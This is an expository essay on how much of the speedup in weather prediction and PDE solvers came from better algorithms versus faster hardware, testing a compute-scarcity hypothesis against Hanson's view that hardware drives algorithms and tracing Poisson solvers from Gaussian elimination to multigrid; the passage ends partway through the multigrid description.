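# Algorithmic and hardware gains in weather prediction and partial differential equation solvers

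## The explanation being tested, and how gains are measured

In numerical weather prediction, a computer program forecasts the weather by starting from an estimate of the atmosphere's current state and stepping the equations of motion forward in time. These equations are partial differential equations (PDEs), which relate the rates at which a quantity changes across space and time. PDEs also describe the electric field around a set of charges, the flow of gas through a burner and much else in physics and engineering. Weather models and general PDE solvers were among the earliest serious uses of electronic computers, and for decades both ran on the largest machines available.

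Weather prediction and partial differential equation (PDE) solvers got faster because computers improved and because the algorithms, the step-by-step methods that computers carry out, improved too. In some fields, algorithms seem to have contributed as much as hardware or more. One explanation, the compute-scarcity hypothesis, is that algorithms account for a large share of progress mainly in fields that were short of computing power, because researchers there had to find better methods. Weather prediction and PDE solvers test this hypothesis because neither was short of computing power in any ordinary sense, yet researchers in both report large algorithmic gains.

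### Three versions of the hypothesis

"Short of computing power" can mean several things, with different consequences for a compute-rich field (one that has regularly used the largest computers of its day).

Compute scarcity can mean a low level of compute. Researchers had small machines, or little time on big ones, and put their effort into methods. If that is why algorithms mattered, algorithms should have contributed only modestly in a compute-rich field, where researchers could use more compute instead. A large algorithmic contribution in weather prediction or PDE solving would be direct evidence against this version of the hypothesis. It would not refute it, because the hypothesis is qualified by "mainly" and these two fields are not a random sample. They attract attention partly because their algorithms improved so much.

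Scarcity can also mean that computing power grew slowly, though a field may have had plenty of it. Algorithms then account for a large share of the progress even if they advanced at an ordinary pace, because hardware contributed so little. If this version is right, the algorithmic share should be small where machines sped up quickly, and a large share alongside a large hardware gain would count against it. The size of the algorithmic gain is a better test than the share of whether scarcity prompts ingenuity. If it does, the gain should be larger where hardware improved little.

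It can also mean that compute was the binding constraint on results, however much of it there was. Compute binds in this sense when more of it, with nothing else changed, would have noticeably improved the results. A weather centre with the largest computer in its country can still be short of compute, because a finer forecast would use all of a machine ten times bigger. Large algorithmic gains in a compute-rich field are therefore consistent with this version. Large gains where something else held results back, such as poor observations, would count against it, as would stagnant algorithms where compute was clearly the limit. But almost any scientist would accept a bigger computer, so it is easy to declare after the fact that compute was binding wherever gains turned up. Testing this version requires separate evidence of how much extra compute would have improved the results.

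### The rival explanation: hardware drives algorithms

Robin Hanson, an economist, gave a different account in a 2013 post on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He started from the coincidence that algorithms and computer hardware seemed to have improved at comparable rates, well within a factor of two on his reading. Hardware had become about a million times cheaper in four decades, which hardly any other useful product had matched. It is also produced very differently, by huge companies under tight coordination, while algorithms come from many small specialists who watch and copy one another.

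Hanson looked for a common cause. Hardware and algorithms are both digital and lend themselves to formal reasoning, but plenty of other digital technologies have grown more slowly. Better software tools might have helped both, or algorithm gains might drive hardware gains unnoticed, but neither idea matched what he had heard about how people in these fields work. The explanation that hardware gains drive algorithm gains roughly fitted what he had heard.

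He described two ways this could happen. Researchers may always have had many decent ideas for algorithms but no means of trying most of them. A faster machine lets them try more, and some turn out better than the best existing method. In a later note to the post, he added that people may already know of better algorithms that are not worth using on small machines. For a problem of size m, an algorithm that takes m² steps is faster than one that takes 1,000m steps until m reaches 1,000, after which it is slower by a growing margin. Each generation of machines would then make another method with a heavy overhead worth using, without any new ideas.

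Both mechanisms reappear in Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, an essay from a research group that studies trends in AI. It lists three places where algorithmic progress might ultimately come from:

- theoretical insights that people can adopt quickly
- insights that people can adopt only once hardware has reached a certain scale
- experiments with new algorithms, which may themselves need a lot of compute

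Quick theoretical insights give no reason for algorithms and hardware to improve at similar rates, but the other two origins do. The essay concludes that compute is probably the deeper cause but advises holding that view only tentatively. That caution seems right, because two similar rates are weak evidence of a causal link, and a third factor could lie behind both. For example, fields with big computers also tend to have permanent scientific staff and big budgets, which can pay for mathematicians as well as machines.

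Improvement in serial hardware, which carries out one operation at a time, had recently slowed, while improvement in parallel hardware had not. Hanson therefore expected gains in serial algorithms to slow and gains in parallel algorithms to continue. The record of discoveries fits this prediction poorly. Li, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress*, surveyed 118 standard problems in computer science and found that discoveries of exact serial algorithms peaked in the 1970s and those of parallel algorithms in the 1980s. Serial chips kept getting faster for decades after the 1970s, and parallel machines are still growing. A simpler explanation for the slowdown is that about half of such problems, according to earlier work that Li and colleagues cite, already have algorithms that can be improved only by a constant factor.

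However, these are the dates when methods were invented. They do not show when people adopted a known method because machines had become large enough, so Hanson's point about overhead still holds.

Hanson's account and the low-level version of the scarcity hypothesis make opposite predictions for a compute-rich field. If hardware drives algorithms, a field whose machines grow quickly should also have large algorithmic gains, roughly similar in size to its hardware gains. The binding-constraint version of the scarcity hypothesis also allows large algorithmic gains in such a field, so their size alone cannot distinguish it from Hanson's account. Their timing might, since a better method that sat unused until machines grew is evidence for Hanson's account, while a method that helped immediately on existing machines is evidence for ingenuity under pressure.

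### Hardware gain, algorithmic gain and algorithmic share

The hardware gain is the factor by which a newer machine runs the same algorithm on the same problem faster. The algorithmic gain is the factor by which a newer algorithm solves the same problem to the same accuracy faster on the same machine. The two multiply to give the total gain. Since logarithms turn multiplication into addition, they offer a natural way to divide the credit:

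algorithmic share = log(algorithmic gain) ÷ log(total gain)

The base of the logarithm does not affect the share, which is 0 if all the progress came from hardware and 1 if all of it came from algorithms.

One example comes from linear programming, the problem of finding the best plan under limits that involve only sums and fixed proportions, such as how much of each product a factory should make from a given stock of materials and machine hours. Hanson quotes a passage about a White House advisory report, in which the time to solve one production-planning problem fell by a factor of 43 million over 15 years. Faster processors accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of 43,000. The base-ten logarithms of these factors are 3 and about 4.63, so the algorithmic share is 4.63 ÷ 7.63, or about 61%. In terms of doublings, hardware contributed about ten and algorithms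 a little over fifteen. Dividing the raw factors (43,000 by 1,000) would overstate the algorithms' lead by suggesting that they accounted for nearly all of the gain.

The algorithmic factor seems to come from a test reported in Bixby (2017), *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming*. Bixby solved a planning model with 401,640 constraints and 1,584,000 variables using successive releases of one commercial solver, CPLEX, all on the same 2.0 GHz Pentium 4. The 1988 release took 29.8 days, the 1997 release 1.5 hours and the 2003 release 59.1 seconds, a speedup of about 43,500 times from first to last. Because only the software changed, this is a very clean measurement for this one model. The hardware factor of 1,000 is less certain. A machine 1,000 times slower would have needed some 82 years for the 1988 run, so nobody can have timed it, and the figure presumably rests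 on processor speeds.

A single model is also limited evidence for a general claim. Sherry and Thompson (2021) object in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* that the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which issued the advisory report, drew a conclusion about "many areas" from linear solvers alone.

Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, used a broader set of test problems. They compared the best result from any solver of around 2001 with the best from any solver of 2020. Hardware became about 20 times faster. Algorithms improved about ninefold for linear programs and about fiftyfold for mixed-integer programs, in which some of the variables must be whole numbers. To measure the hardware gain, they ran one old solver on 33 problems, on an 870 MHz Pentium III and on a modern desktop chip. The speed-up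 averaged 21 but ranged from 16 to nearly 47. The clock rate had risen only four- or fivefold, so the hardware gain had to be measured rather than taken from the chips' specifications.

The table sets these cases beside two others that Hanson quotes. The shares are arithmetic from the gains.

| Problem | Period | Hardware gain | Algorithmic gain | Algorithmic share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
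| One production-planning model | 15 years | 1,000 | 43,000 | 61% | Hanson |
| Linear programs | 2001–2020 | 20 | 9 | 42% | Koch and colleagues |
| Mixed-integer programs | 2001–2020 | 20 | 50 | 57% | Koch and colleagues |
| Sparse linear systems | 25 years | 10⁴ | 10⁶ | 60% | Hanson |
| N-body problem (many bodies attracting one another) | 30 years | 10⁷ | 10¹⁰ | 59% | Hanson |

The shares look remarkably alike, but that should not be given too much weight. Hanson quoted from Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) shortly before it appeared, and the report's overall estimate is lower, with algorithmic gains roughly 50 to 100% as large as hardware gains. If that compares logarithms, as a comparison of growth rates would, the algorithmic share is between a third and a half. Grace's physics simulations were also selected after the fact because they showed gains from software.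 The hardware gains for sparse systems and for the N-body problem differ by a factor of 1,000 although the periods differ by only five years, so whoever compiled them must have had different machines in mind or counted differently.

A share also doesn't measure pace, since a field that gained a factor of 2 from each source has the same share as one that gained 1,000 from each. And it treats the two gains as independent. If Hanson is right, some of the 43,000-fold algorithmic gain exists only because of the 1,000-fold hardware gain, so the 61% describes how the speed-up divides but not what caused it. The two gains are also hard to measure separately. Koch and colleagues point out that old solvers cannot fully exploit a modern chip and that the newest ones will not run on an old machine. The algorithmic gain therefore has to be measured on the new machine, where the old code is at a disadvantage.

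### Grids, elliptic equations and flops

A computer cannot store the temperature at each of the infinitely many points in a room, so a PDE solver usually keeps values only at the points of a regular grid. A cube with n points along each side has n³ unknowns to find, or a million when n is 100. Halving the spacing multiplies the number of unknowns by eight. In a simulation that moves forward in time, a finer grid often requires shorter time steps too. In that case the total computation rises about sixteenfold, so researchers with very large computers can still use larger ones.

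An elliptic equation is a PDE for a steady state, in which the solution at each point depends on data everywhere in the domain. For example, suppose one end of a metal rod is held at 0 degrees and the other at 100 until the temperatures along it stop changing. If three evenly spaced grid points lie between the ends, each has the average temperature of its two neighbours, and the only values that satisfy this are 25, 50 and 75 degrees. Changing the temperature at either end changes all three, so the solver has to find them together.

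The obvious method is to guess the values, then repeatedly replace each one with the average of its neighbours. Starting from zero, three passes give 12.5, 25 and 62.5, which are still some way from the solution. The influence of the hot end travels one grid point per pass, so a grid with hundreds of points along each side needs a very large number of passes to settle. Much of the work on elliptic solvers has been a search for faster ways to carry that influence across the grid. The computer is solving a sparse linear system, a large set of simple equations with only a few unknowns in each, which is the kind of problem in the fourth row of the table.

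The standard test case is Poisson's equation, which gives, for example, the electric potential produced by a given distribution of charge. The field's most quoted figure for algorithmic progress, a factor of about 16 million between 1947 and 1984, is for solving this equation on a cube.

A flop is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. One pass over the rod takes two flops per point, an addition and a multiplication by one half. On a cube each point has six neighbours, so the same averaging takes five additions and one multiplication, and a pass over a million points takes six million flops. Flop counts are convenient for comparing algorithms because, unlike running times, they do not depend on the machine. Running time depends partly on how quickly the machine can fetch numbers from memory. When Koch and colleagues kept the other cores of their processor busy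 with a memory-heavy task, the performance of their test program halved.

### Why a gain needs a fixed problem and a fixed accuracy

An algorithmic gain usually depends on the size of the problem. Sherry and Thompson compared the first and latest algorithms for finding the nearest neighbour of a point in a set of data. The same inventions made the search 15 times faster with a hundred items and about 4 million times faster with a hundred million. Across 110 families of algorithms, 18% improved faster than hardware on problems of size one thousand, 30% at one million and 43% at one billion. A gain that grows with the size of the problem or the compute budget is scale-dependent. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents evidence that language-model training may show the same pattern.

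This matters for the scarcity hypothesis because fields with more compute solve bigger problems. The same invention therefore produces a larger measured gain in a field with large machines than in one with small machines, even if researchers in both are equally clever. A large algorithmic gain in weather prediction or PDE solving could partly reflect the size of the computers.

The measured gain also depends on the problem size chosen for the comparison. It may look small at the sizes people could handle in the early years and enormous at today's size, for which nobody would have used the old method. Koch and colleagues encountered an extreme case with a linear program that had more than 29 million variables. No solver could handle it when it became public in 2008, and one solved it in 2009 after 139 days, which makes the progress in that first year infinite. They warn that whoever picks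 the test problems and the time limit can produce any speed-up by adding problems that the old codes fail on and raising the time limit.

Accuracy needs to be held constant for a similar reason, because algorithms can often run faster by allowing more error. Li and colleagues give the example of the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a list of stops. An exact solution for 85,900 stops took 136 years of processor time. An approximate algorithm that guarantees a route at most one and a half times the shortest can handle up to 100,000 stops in minutes. Any description of this difference as an algorithmic gain should include the fact that the approximate route may be 50% longer.

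A PDE solver has two sources of error. The grid is an approximation, and the solver may stop before its values have fully settled. Stopping earlier or using a coarser grid makes a method look faster. A coarser grid is a real gain only if a better formula gets the same accuracy from fewer points. Otherwise, the answer is just less accurate. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), who studied claims about machine-learning PDE solvers in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, say a fair comparison needs equal accuracy or equal running time, and an efficient standard method as the baseline. The choice of baseline matters as much as the first requirement, because almost any method beats one that specialists abandoned decades ago.

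One can also hold the hardware fixed and measure how much the result improves. MIRI published Grace's report, and its announcement, *“Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains” Released*, defines algorithmic progress this way. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* instead holds the outcome fixed and counts the reduction in the compute needed to train a model to the same capability. This gives a factor that one can put into the formula for the share, whereas holding the hardware fixed gives an improvement in quality, which becomes a factor only if one knows how much extra compute would have produced the same improvement.

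Algorithmic gains are fairly easy to measure for Poisson's equation, because the problem has an exact mathematical statement and anyone can check the error of a solution. They are harder to measure for weather prediction. Sherry and Thompson left it out of their survey, along with chess ratings, because such benchmarks lack either a mathematically defined problem or an answer that can be verified as the best. When forecasts run faster, forecast centres usually soon use the time saved for a finer grid or more observations. Any figure for algorithmic progress in forecasting therefore depends on an estimate of how much the extra computing power improved the forecasts.

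## How much computing power weather prediction and PDE simulation had

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann was building a computer at Princeton and chose weather forecasting as one of its three main applications. That machine ran late, so in 1950 the meteorologist Jule Charney and his colleagues borrowed time on the US Army's ENIAC, completed four years earlier. The team worked for 33 days and nights and took about 24 hours to compute a 24-hour forecast (Yang 2025, *The First Compute Arms Race*). Breakdowns took up some of those 24 hours, according to NOAA's *The History of Numerical Weather Prediction*, and the team thought better handling of the input data could halve the total.

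### National weather services, 1954 to 1978

Sweden's BESK, which was briefly the fastest computer in the world, ran real-time forecasts for a military exercise in September 1954. The US weather services installed an IBM 701 in March 1955. NOAA's *Our History* gives the 701's speed as 1,000 operations per second at peak and 300 in sustained use. The first model had three atmospheric levels, and forecasters found its output unusable. Useful forecasts began only in 1958, when the services had a faster IBM 704 and went back to a one-level model with better numerical methods. The three-level model had needed more computation but produced worse forecasts, so computing speed wasn't the only limit on forecast quality.

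Yang's dates for five countries allow a rough test of the scarcity hypothesis within the field. Sweden, the US, Japan and Canada each began routine forecasts in the year they first had a dedicated computer. The Met Office, the UK's national weather service, borrowed computers for most of the 1950s, first from Lyons, a catering company that had built its own, and later from Manchester University at weekends. Its research director preferred a more realistic model that needed more computation, and the work made little progress between 1956 and 1959. The computer it bought in 1959 ran at about 300 flops per second, compared with 12,000 for the IBM 704 that Japan bought the same year.

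In weather prediction, a shortage of computing power seems to have caused delay more than it encouraged ingenuity, though other factors also differed between forecasting groups. The Met Office started routine forecasts only in 1965, six years after it got its own computer, when a new director insisted on it. Japanese researchers with almost no money and a slow relay computer did original work, including the first use of simple numerical models to track typhoons.

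By 1968 the US service had a CDC 6600, which Yang puts at 3 million floating-point operations per second. *The IBM 7090 Era in Numerical Weather Prediction*, a set of personal notes by michalbrennek, says it was the world's fastest computer from 1964 to 1969 and ran about 30 times faster than the IBM 7090 of 1960. The notes are a weaker source than the others, but the 30-fold speedup matches Yang's figures. According to the notes, this speedup made it possible to solve a fuller set of equations, at several levels across a hemisphere, in time for a daily forecast. That resembles Hanson's idea of known methods waiting for big enough machines, although a fuller model gives a better answer rather than the same answer faster.

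### ECMWF and the world rankings

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) began by renting 40 hours a week on a CDC 6600 in 1975. A ten-day forecast would have taken that machine 12 days (Hawkins, 2025, *Past, present, and future of HPC at ECMWF*). The Cray-1A that ECMWF installed in 1978 cut the time to five hours, a speedup of about 58, which is close to the ratio between the two machines' rated speeds.

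Since 1993 the TOP500 project has ranked the world's fastest computers twice a year by the Linpack benchmark, which measures how fast they solve a large system of linear equations. According to TOP500's *ECMWF*, the centre's best machine ranked 12th in June 1993, 8th in November 1997 and 6th in June 2004. Its rank fell between purchases and rose after them, for example from 86th in June 1996 to 10th that November. In June 2016 ECMWF still ranked 18th.

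The same page ranks ECMWF 298th in June 2025, but this is misleading because the page omits ECMWF's current system. It still lists the 2016 Cray computers, which ECMWF replaced for operational forecasts in 2022.

The US service was in a similar position. In 2000 it began running an IBM SP with a peak speed of 690 billion flops, under a $35 million lease. Route Fifty's *Weather computer zooms in* (2000) reports that this machine replaced a Cray C90 damaged in a fire. The table lists some machines from these histories and from the current systems described below. Some speeds are theoretical peaks and others are Linpack results, so small differences mean little.

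| Year | Service | Machine | Flops per second | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | US | IBM 701 | 10³ (operations) | NOAA |
| 1958 | US | IBM 704 | 1.2 × 10⁴ | Yang |
| 1968 | US | CDC 6600 | 3 × 10⁶ | Yang |
| 1973 | US | IBM 360/195 | 10⁷ | Yang |
| 1978 | ECMWF | Cray-1A | 1.6 × 10⁸ | Hawkins |
| 1993 | ECMWF | Cray C90 | 1.4 × 10¹⁰ | TOP500 |
| 2000 | US | IBM SP | 6.9 × 10¹¹ | Route Fifty |
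| 2004 | ECMWF | IBM p690, two clusters | 9 × 10¹² each | TOP500 |
| 2016 | ECMWF | Cray XC40, two clusters | 3.9 × 10¹⁵ each | TOP500 |
| 2025 | ECMWF | Atos BullSequana, four clusters | 2.6 × 10¹⁶ in all | Hawkins |
| 2025 | UK | Microsoft cloud system | 6 × 10¹⁶ | Met Office |

### The current machines

ECMWF's current computer is an Atos BullSequana XH2000 in Bologna with more than a million processor cores. It took over the forecasts on 18 October 2022, under a contract worth over 80 million euros, according to ECMWF's *Supercomputer facility*. Its speed is about 26 petaflops (26 × 10¹⁵ floating-point operations per second). ECMWF plans to install a successor during 2027 that will include hardware suited to training machine-learning models.

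The Met Office switched in May 2025 to a machine that Microsoft runs for it as a cloud service. The Met Office's *A year of cloud-powered weather forecasting* quotes a Microsoft executive who says the machine has about 1.8 million cores, runs at about 60 petaflops and is widely regarded as the most advanced system devoted to weather. That speed is well above those of the other two services.

The US service has two identical machines, Dogwood and Cactus, one of which is a backup. NOAA reported that each ran at 12.1 petaflops at launch in 2022 and that they ranked 49th and 50th in the world. An upgrade later raised each to 14.5 petaflops, according to ECO Magazine's *NOAA Completes Upgrade to Weather and Climate Supercomputer System*. By June 2025 the higher-ranked machine had fallen to 143rd, according to TOP500's *GDIT/NOAA/WCOSS*. Yang writes that the US weather agency has only 8 petaflops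 against 30 for the Europeans. The US figure is too low, but the European machine is still larger than either US one.

In July 2026 NOAA announced that it would move its weather prediction supercomputing to Google's cloud by December 2027 (MeriTalk, *NOAA Moves Weather Prediction Supercomputing to Google Cloud*). In late October the agency was still working out how to make the transition (Robles 2026, *NOAA wants better forecasts*).

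None of the three services now has a computer nearly as powerful as the world's largest, and their computing power is growing more slowly than it used to. ECMWF's rated speed rose roughly a hundredfold per decade from 1978 to 2016, but only 3.3 times from the Crays of 2016 to the system of 2022, or about sevenfold per decade. The Met Office went from 16 petaflops in 2015 to 60 in 2025. Weather prediction is therefore a better example of a compute-rich field before about 2016 than since. In the last decade it fits the slow-growth version of the scarcity hypothesis rather well.

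### Physical simulation on the largest computers

Simulations of physical systems had even better access to the top machines, because much of the work took place at national laboratories that owned them. The Association for Computing Machinery's annual Gordon Bell Prize gives some idea of who used these machines. Its peak-performance category rewards the fastest run on a significant scientific or engineering problem. David Keyes, an applied mathematician who has shared the prize, counts 32 of the 37 peak-performance winners as physics. In *For What Should the Bell Toll?*, he also compares each winner's speed with the Linpack speed of the world's top machine at the time. The ratio ranges from 9% to 160%, with a median of about 50%, so the typical winner must have had a large part of one of the largest computers.

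The count is limited as evidence about PDEs, partly because physics here includes simulations of particles as well as fields. The two winners that beat the top Linpack speed both used special-purpose machines, GRAPE and Anton, built to simulate gravitating bodies and molecules respectively. A prize for flops per second also attracts methods that use a lot of flops. Keyes describes a compressed matrix method from his own group that finishes about ten times sooner than the standard one at the required accuracy but keeps the hardware less busy, so it would have scored worse on the prize's original measure.

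In 2003, research on nuclear fusion used 32% of the processor cycles at the National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center (NERSC), a US Department of Energy centre that serves many sciences. This research models a hot plasma held in a magnetic field. Keyes (2008), in *Scientific Discovery through Advanced Computing*, says that solving linear systems in two codes, M3D and NIMROD, took well over 90% of "these cycles". It isn't clear whether he means all the fusion cycles or only those two codes' share. If he means all of them, more than a quarter of the centre's cycles that year went into solving the kind of sparse linear system that arises when a PDE is solved on a grid.

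### Growth compared with machine learning

The speed of the top machines grew a thousandfold per decade from 1988 to 2008, but much more slowly before that and more slowly afterwards. Keyes, in *Exaflop/s, Seriously!*, a lecture from around 2011, dates the milestones to 1988 for 10⁹ flops per second, 1998 for 10¹² and 2008 for 10¹⁵. The lecture repeats the common claim that the thousandfold rate held for more than 30 years. However, the Cray-1A already had a sixth of the 1988 speed in 1978, and the US machine Frontier reached 10¹⁸ only in 2022.

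A thousandfold increase per decade is a doubling every year. ECMWF's machines sped up by an average of about 1.5 times a year from 1978 to 2025, or 56-fold per decade. Computing power in machine learning has grown much faster than either. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the training compute of frontier models had risen four- to fivefold a year since 2010, which works out at between one million and ten million times per decade. The figures aren't exactly comparable, because training compute is a total number of flops and a machine's speed is a rate. A laboratory can increase the total by training for longer or by spending more on chips, and machine learning started from a small base. ECMWF can't extend its computing time in this way, because it has to produce new forecasts every day.

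Chip design has recently favoured machine learning as well. Simulations have traditionally stored each number in 64 bits, while neural network training uses 16 or fewer. In Keyes's figures for NVIDIA's processors, the peak speed of 16-bit matrix arithmetic rose from 312 to 2,250 trillion flops per second between the 2020 and 2025 generations. The peak for 64-bit matrix arithmetic rose from 19.5 to 67, then fell to 40. A PDE solver that needs 64-bit precision has therefore gained only about a factor of two from five years of these processors.

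### Why large machines were still too small

A weather forecast has to finish in time to be used, which limits how fine its grid can be even when the forecast takes only a few hours. On the rented CDC 6600, which was among the fastest machines of its generation, ECMWF's ten-day forecast would have finished two days after the period it covered. The centre also has to keep spare capacity for technical faults and urgent reruns, according to *Why ECMWF needs both supercomputing and cloud services* (Modigliani, Palkovič and colleagues, 2026).

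According to *ECMWF Site Update* (Treiber, 2024), a quarter of ECMWF's computer goes to time-critical forecasting, a quarter to member states, and the rest to ECMWF's research department. So around half of one of Europe's larger computers is used to develop and test better methods. This is how Hanson's first mechanism, in which more hardware lets researchers try more ideas, would work in practice.

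Finer grids can use up any increase in computing speed. Before buying the Atos system, ECMWF expected about five times the sustained performance of its predecessor, and planned to use it partly to refine its ensemble from a grid spacing of 18 km to about 10 km. An ensemble is a set of forecasts from slightly different starting conditions, which shows how uncertain the outcome is. Going from 18 to 10 km multiplies the number of grid columns by 3.2, and if the time step shrinks in proportion, the amount of computation rises 5.8 times, which is more than the whole expected gain.

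It is harder to establish how much each centre would gain from more compute. ECMWF said in *Computing power is the backbone for sustaining world-leading weather forecasts* (2026) that forecast performance was "increasingly defined by access to computing power, data and artificial intelligence", but it was asking governments to pay for a new machine at the time. David Michaud, who directs central operations at the US National Weather Service, told FedScoop in *NWS transition to cloud supercomputing could help fuel AI weather prediction* that the service had looked beyond building the fastest or largest system it could, and had weighed computing power against the flexibility of the cloud. So it probably did not think speed was its only problem.

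Most researchers in physical simulation have no daily deadline, but they were at least as short of compute as weather forecasters. In his 2008 talk, Keyes listed what various fields would do with 100 to 1,000 times more. Climate modellers wanted to refine their grids from 160 to 40 km for the atmosphere and from 105 to 15 km for the ocean. If time steps shrink along with the grid, these changes multiply the computation by 64 and 343, even without new physics. Resolving the ocean's smaller eddies would take a still finer grid, with a spacing below 10 km. Astrophysicists modelling supernovae needed at least 512 grid points in each direction, 64 angles of travel for the neutrinos and 24 energy groups for each of six neutrino types. This comes to about 1.2 trillion values, which the computer would have to update over millions of time steps.

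## Poisson's equation on a cube, 1947 to 1984

Physical simulations spend much of their time solving elliptic equations, and Poisson's equation on a cube has the clearest record of algorithmic progress. The most quoted account is in the U.S. Department of Energy's *A Science-Based Case for Large-Scale Simulation* (2003), known as SCaLeS, in which more than 300 scientists argued for more spending on simulation. They wrote that better algorithms alone had made computing the electric potential of a charge distribution more than a million times faster over four decades, and that hardware had gained about as much over the same period. They illustrated the comparison with a grid of 64 points per side.

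Keyes, the report's editor-in-chief, gave more exact figures in his 2008 talk. The number of flops needed by the best algorithm fell from n⁷ to n³, a gain of n⁴. At n = 64 this is 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, enough to cut a six-month calculation to one second. He compared this with hardware speed, which doubled every 18 months and so also grew by a factor of 2²⁴ over about 36 years. On these figures the algorithmic share is exactly one half.

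His table lists four methods:

| Year | Method | Credited to | Numbers stored | Flops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 | Banded Gaussian elimination | von Neumann and Goldstine | n⁵ | n⁷ |
| 1950 | Optimal successive over-relaxation | Young | n³ | n⁴ log n |
| 1971 | Conjugate gradients | Reid | n³ | n³·⁵ log n |
| 1984 | Full multigrid | Brandt | n³ | n³ |

These flop counts leave out constant factors, so 2n⁷ and 100n⁷ would both appear as n⁷. All four methods solve the same set of equations, one for each of the n³ grid points. In each equation, six times the potential at a point, minus the sum of the potentials at its six neighbours, equals a known number that depends on the charge at that point. The potential on the surface of the cube is known.

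### Banded Gaussian elimination

Gaussian elimination is the method schools teach for solving two or three simultaneous equations. It uses one equation to express the first unknown in terms of the others, then substitutes that expression into the remaining equations to remove the unknown. Repeating this step leaves one equation with one unknown. Solving that equation and working backwards gives the other values.

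Because the equations come from a grid, solving them takes less computation than solving an arbitrary set of the same size. If the points are numbered along each row, then row by row, then layer by layer, a point's most distant neighbour in the numbering is the one directly above or below it, n² places away. Each equation involves only unknowns within n² places of its own, so the nonzero coefficients lie in a band around the diagonal of the matrix.

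Eliminating one unknown changes at most the next n² equations, and up to n² coefficients in each. Every change takes a multiplication and a subtraction, so eliminating one unknown takes 2n⁴ flops and eliminating all n³ takes 2n⁷. The computer also has to store the band, with n² numbers for each of n³ equations, or n⁵ in total. The original equations have only seven coefficients each, but elimination fills in the zeros between them.

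At n = 64 this comes to about 8.8 trillion flops and a billion stored numbers, for a solution that has 262,144 values. The arithmetic would take about 15 hours at the rated speed of the Cray-1A that ECMWF installed in 1978. On the IBM 701 of 1955, at its peak of 1,000 operations per second, it would take about 280 years.

### Successive over-relaxation

Instead of using elimination, one can guess the potentials and improve them by repeated averaging, as in the metal rod example. Each pass takes little computation, but many passes are needed. The error slowest to shrink is a single smooth hump spanning the whole cube. One pass multiplies it by cos(π/(n+1)), or roughly 1 − π²/(2n²). *CS556 Iterative Methods Homework 2*, a set of model answers from a University of Illinois course, derives this factor. At n = 64 it is 0.9988, so a pass removes about 0.12% of the hump, and cutting the error by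 a factor of a million takes nearly 12,000 passes.

In 1950 the mathematician David Young worked out a method, called over-relaxation, that does far better with almost the same arithmetic. It uses each new value as soon as it is available instead of waiting for the next pass, and it moves each value past the average of its neighbours. If plain averaging would change a value by 1, over-relaxation changes it by ω, a number between 1 and 2. Removing smooth errors takes many small corrections in the same direction, so larger corrections help.

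The best choice of ω is 2/(1 + sin(π/(n+1))), or about 1.91 at n = 64. Each pass then multiplies the error by ω − 1, which is roughly 1 − 2π/n. This factor differs from 1 by an amount proportional to 1/n, rather than 1/n² as before, so the number of passes grows in proportion to n.

The logarithm in the table comes from the accuracy required. The grid's own error is proportional to 1/n², and there is little point in solving its equations much more accurately than that. The solver therefore has to shrink its starting error by a factor of about n², and the number of passes this takes is

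ln(n²) ÷ (2π/n) = (n ln n)/π

At n = 64 that is about 85 passes. Each takes about ten flops per point, so the total is about 220 million flops, some 39,000 times fewer than elimination takes.

### Conjugate gradients

The conjugate gradient method solves the equations by finding the potentials that minimise a certain energy, which is a bowl-shaped function of the n³ potentials. The method starts from a guess and moves downhill in a straight line until the energy stops falling. Going straight downhill again from there would undo some of the progress, so the method adds a multiple of the previous direction to the new downhill direction, chosen so that the new step leaves the earlier minimisation intact.

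The number of steps grows with the square root of the ratio between the bowl's steepest and shallowest curvature. On the cube this ratio is about 4n²/π², so the number of steps grows in proportion to n and the total work grows as n⁴ log n. That is no better than successive over-relaxation, although the user no longer has to find the right ω.

The table's figure of n³·⁵ log n requires a preconditioner, a fast approximate solver that the method applies at every step to make the bowl rounder. Good preconditioners of the 1970s reduced the ratio to a multiple of n and the number of steps to a multiple of √n. Without one, the method could not reach n³·⁵. James Demmel's textbook *Applied Numerical Linear Algebra* points to a limit on every method that computes new values only from neighbouring points. In such a method, influence moves a fixed distance per pass, so crossing the grid takes about n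 passes of n³ flops each. A preconditioner can carry influence across the grid in a single step.

At n = 64, √n is 8, but a preconditioned step takes several times as much work as a pass of over-relaxation, so the total work fell by much less than a factor of eight. Magnus Hestenes and Eduard Stiefel published the conjugate gradient method itself in 1952, before the date given. John Reid's work in 1971 drew attention to its value for very large sparse systems.

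### Full multigrid

Multigrid relies on averaging to remove some errors very quickly. For example, one pass along a line of points might replace each value with the mean of its old value and the average of its two neighbours. An error that alternates between +1 and −1 disappears in a single pass, because the neighbours of a +1 average to −1, and the mean of +1 and −1 is zero. A wave that repeats every four points shrinks by half. In general, one pass multiplies a wave by cos²(π/λ), where λ is its length in grid spacings. For a wave 128 spacings long, which forms a single smooth hump on a line of 64 spacings, the factor is 0.9994. Simple iteration therefore removes short waves in a few passes but barely reduces long ones.

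A wave's length matters only relative to the grid spacing. Removing every second grid point turns a wave 128 spacings long into one 64 spacings long. After five such coarsenings it is only four spacings long, so a single pass halves its amplitude. Passes on the coarser grids also take much less computation, because those grids have far fewer points.

The computer cannot simply throw away the fine grid, because it needs the fine detail of the solution. What it moves to the coarse grid is the error. Given approximate potentials, it can compute the residual, the amount by which each equation fails to balance. The unknown error satisfies Poisson's equation again, with the residual in place of the charge. After a few averaging passes the error is smooth, so a coarse grid can represent it well. One round of the method, known as a V-cycle, goes as follows:

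1. Make one or two averaging passes on the fine grid, which remove the short-wave error.
2. Compute the residual, and average it onto a grid with half as many points per side.
3. Solve for the error on that grid by the same procedure, using still coarser grids, until the grid is so small that a direct solution costs almost nothing.
4. Interpolate the error back to the fine grid and use it to correct the potentials.
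5. Make one or two more passes to remove the short-wave errors that interpolation introduced.

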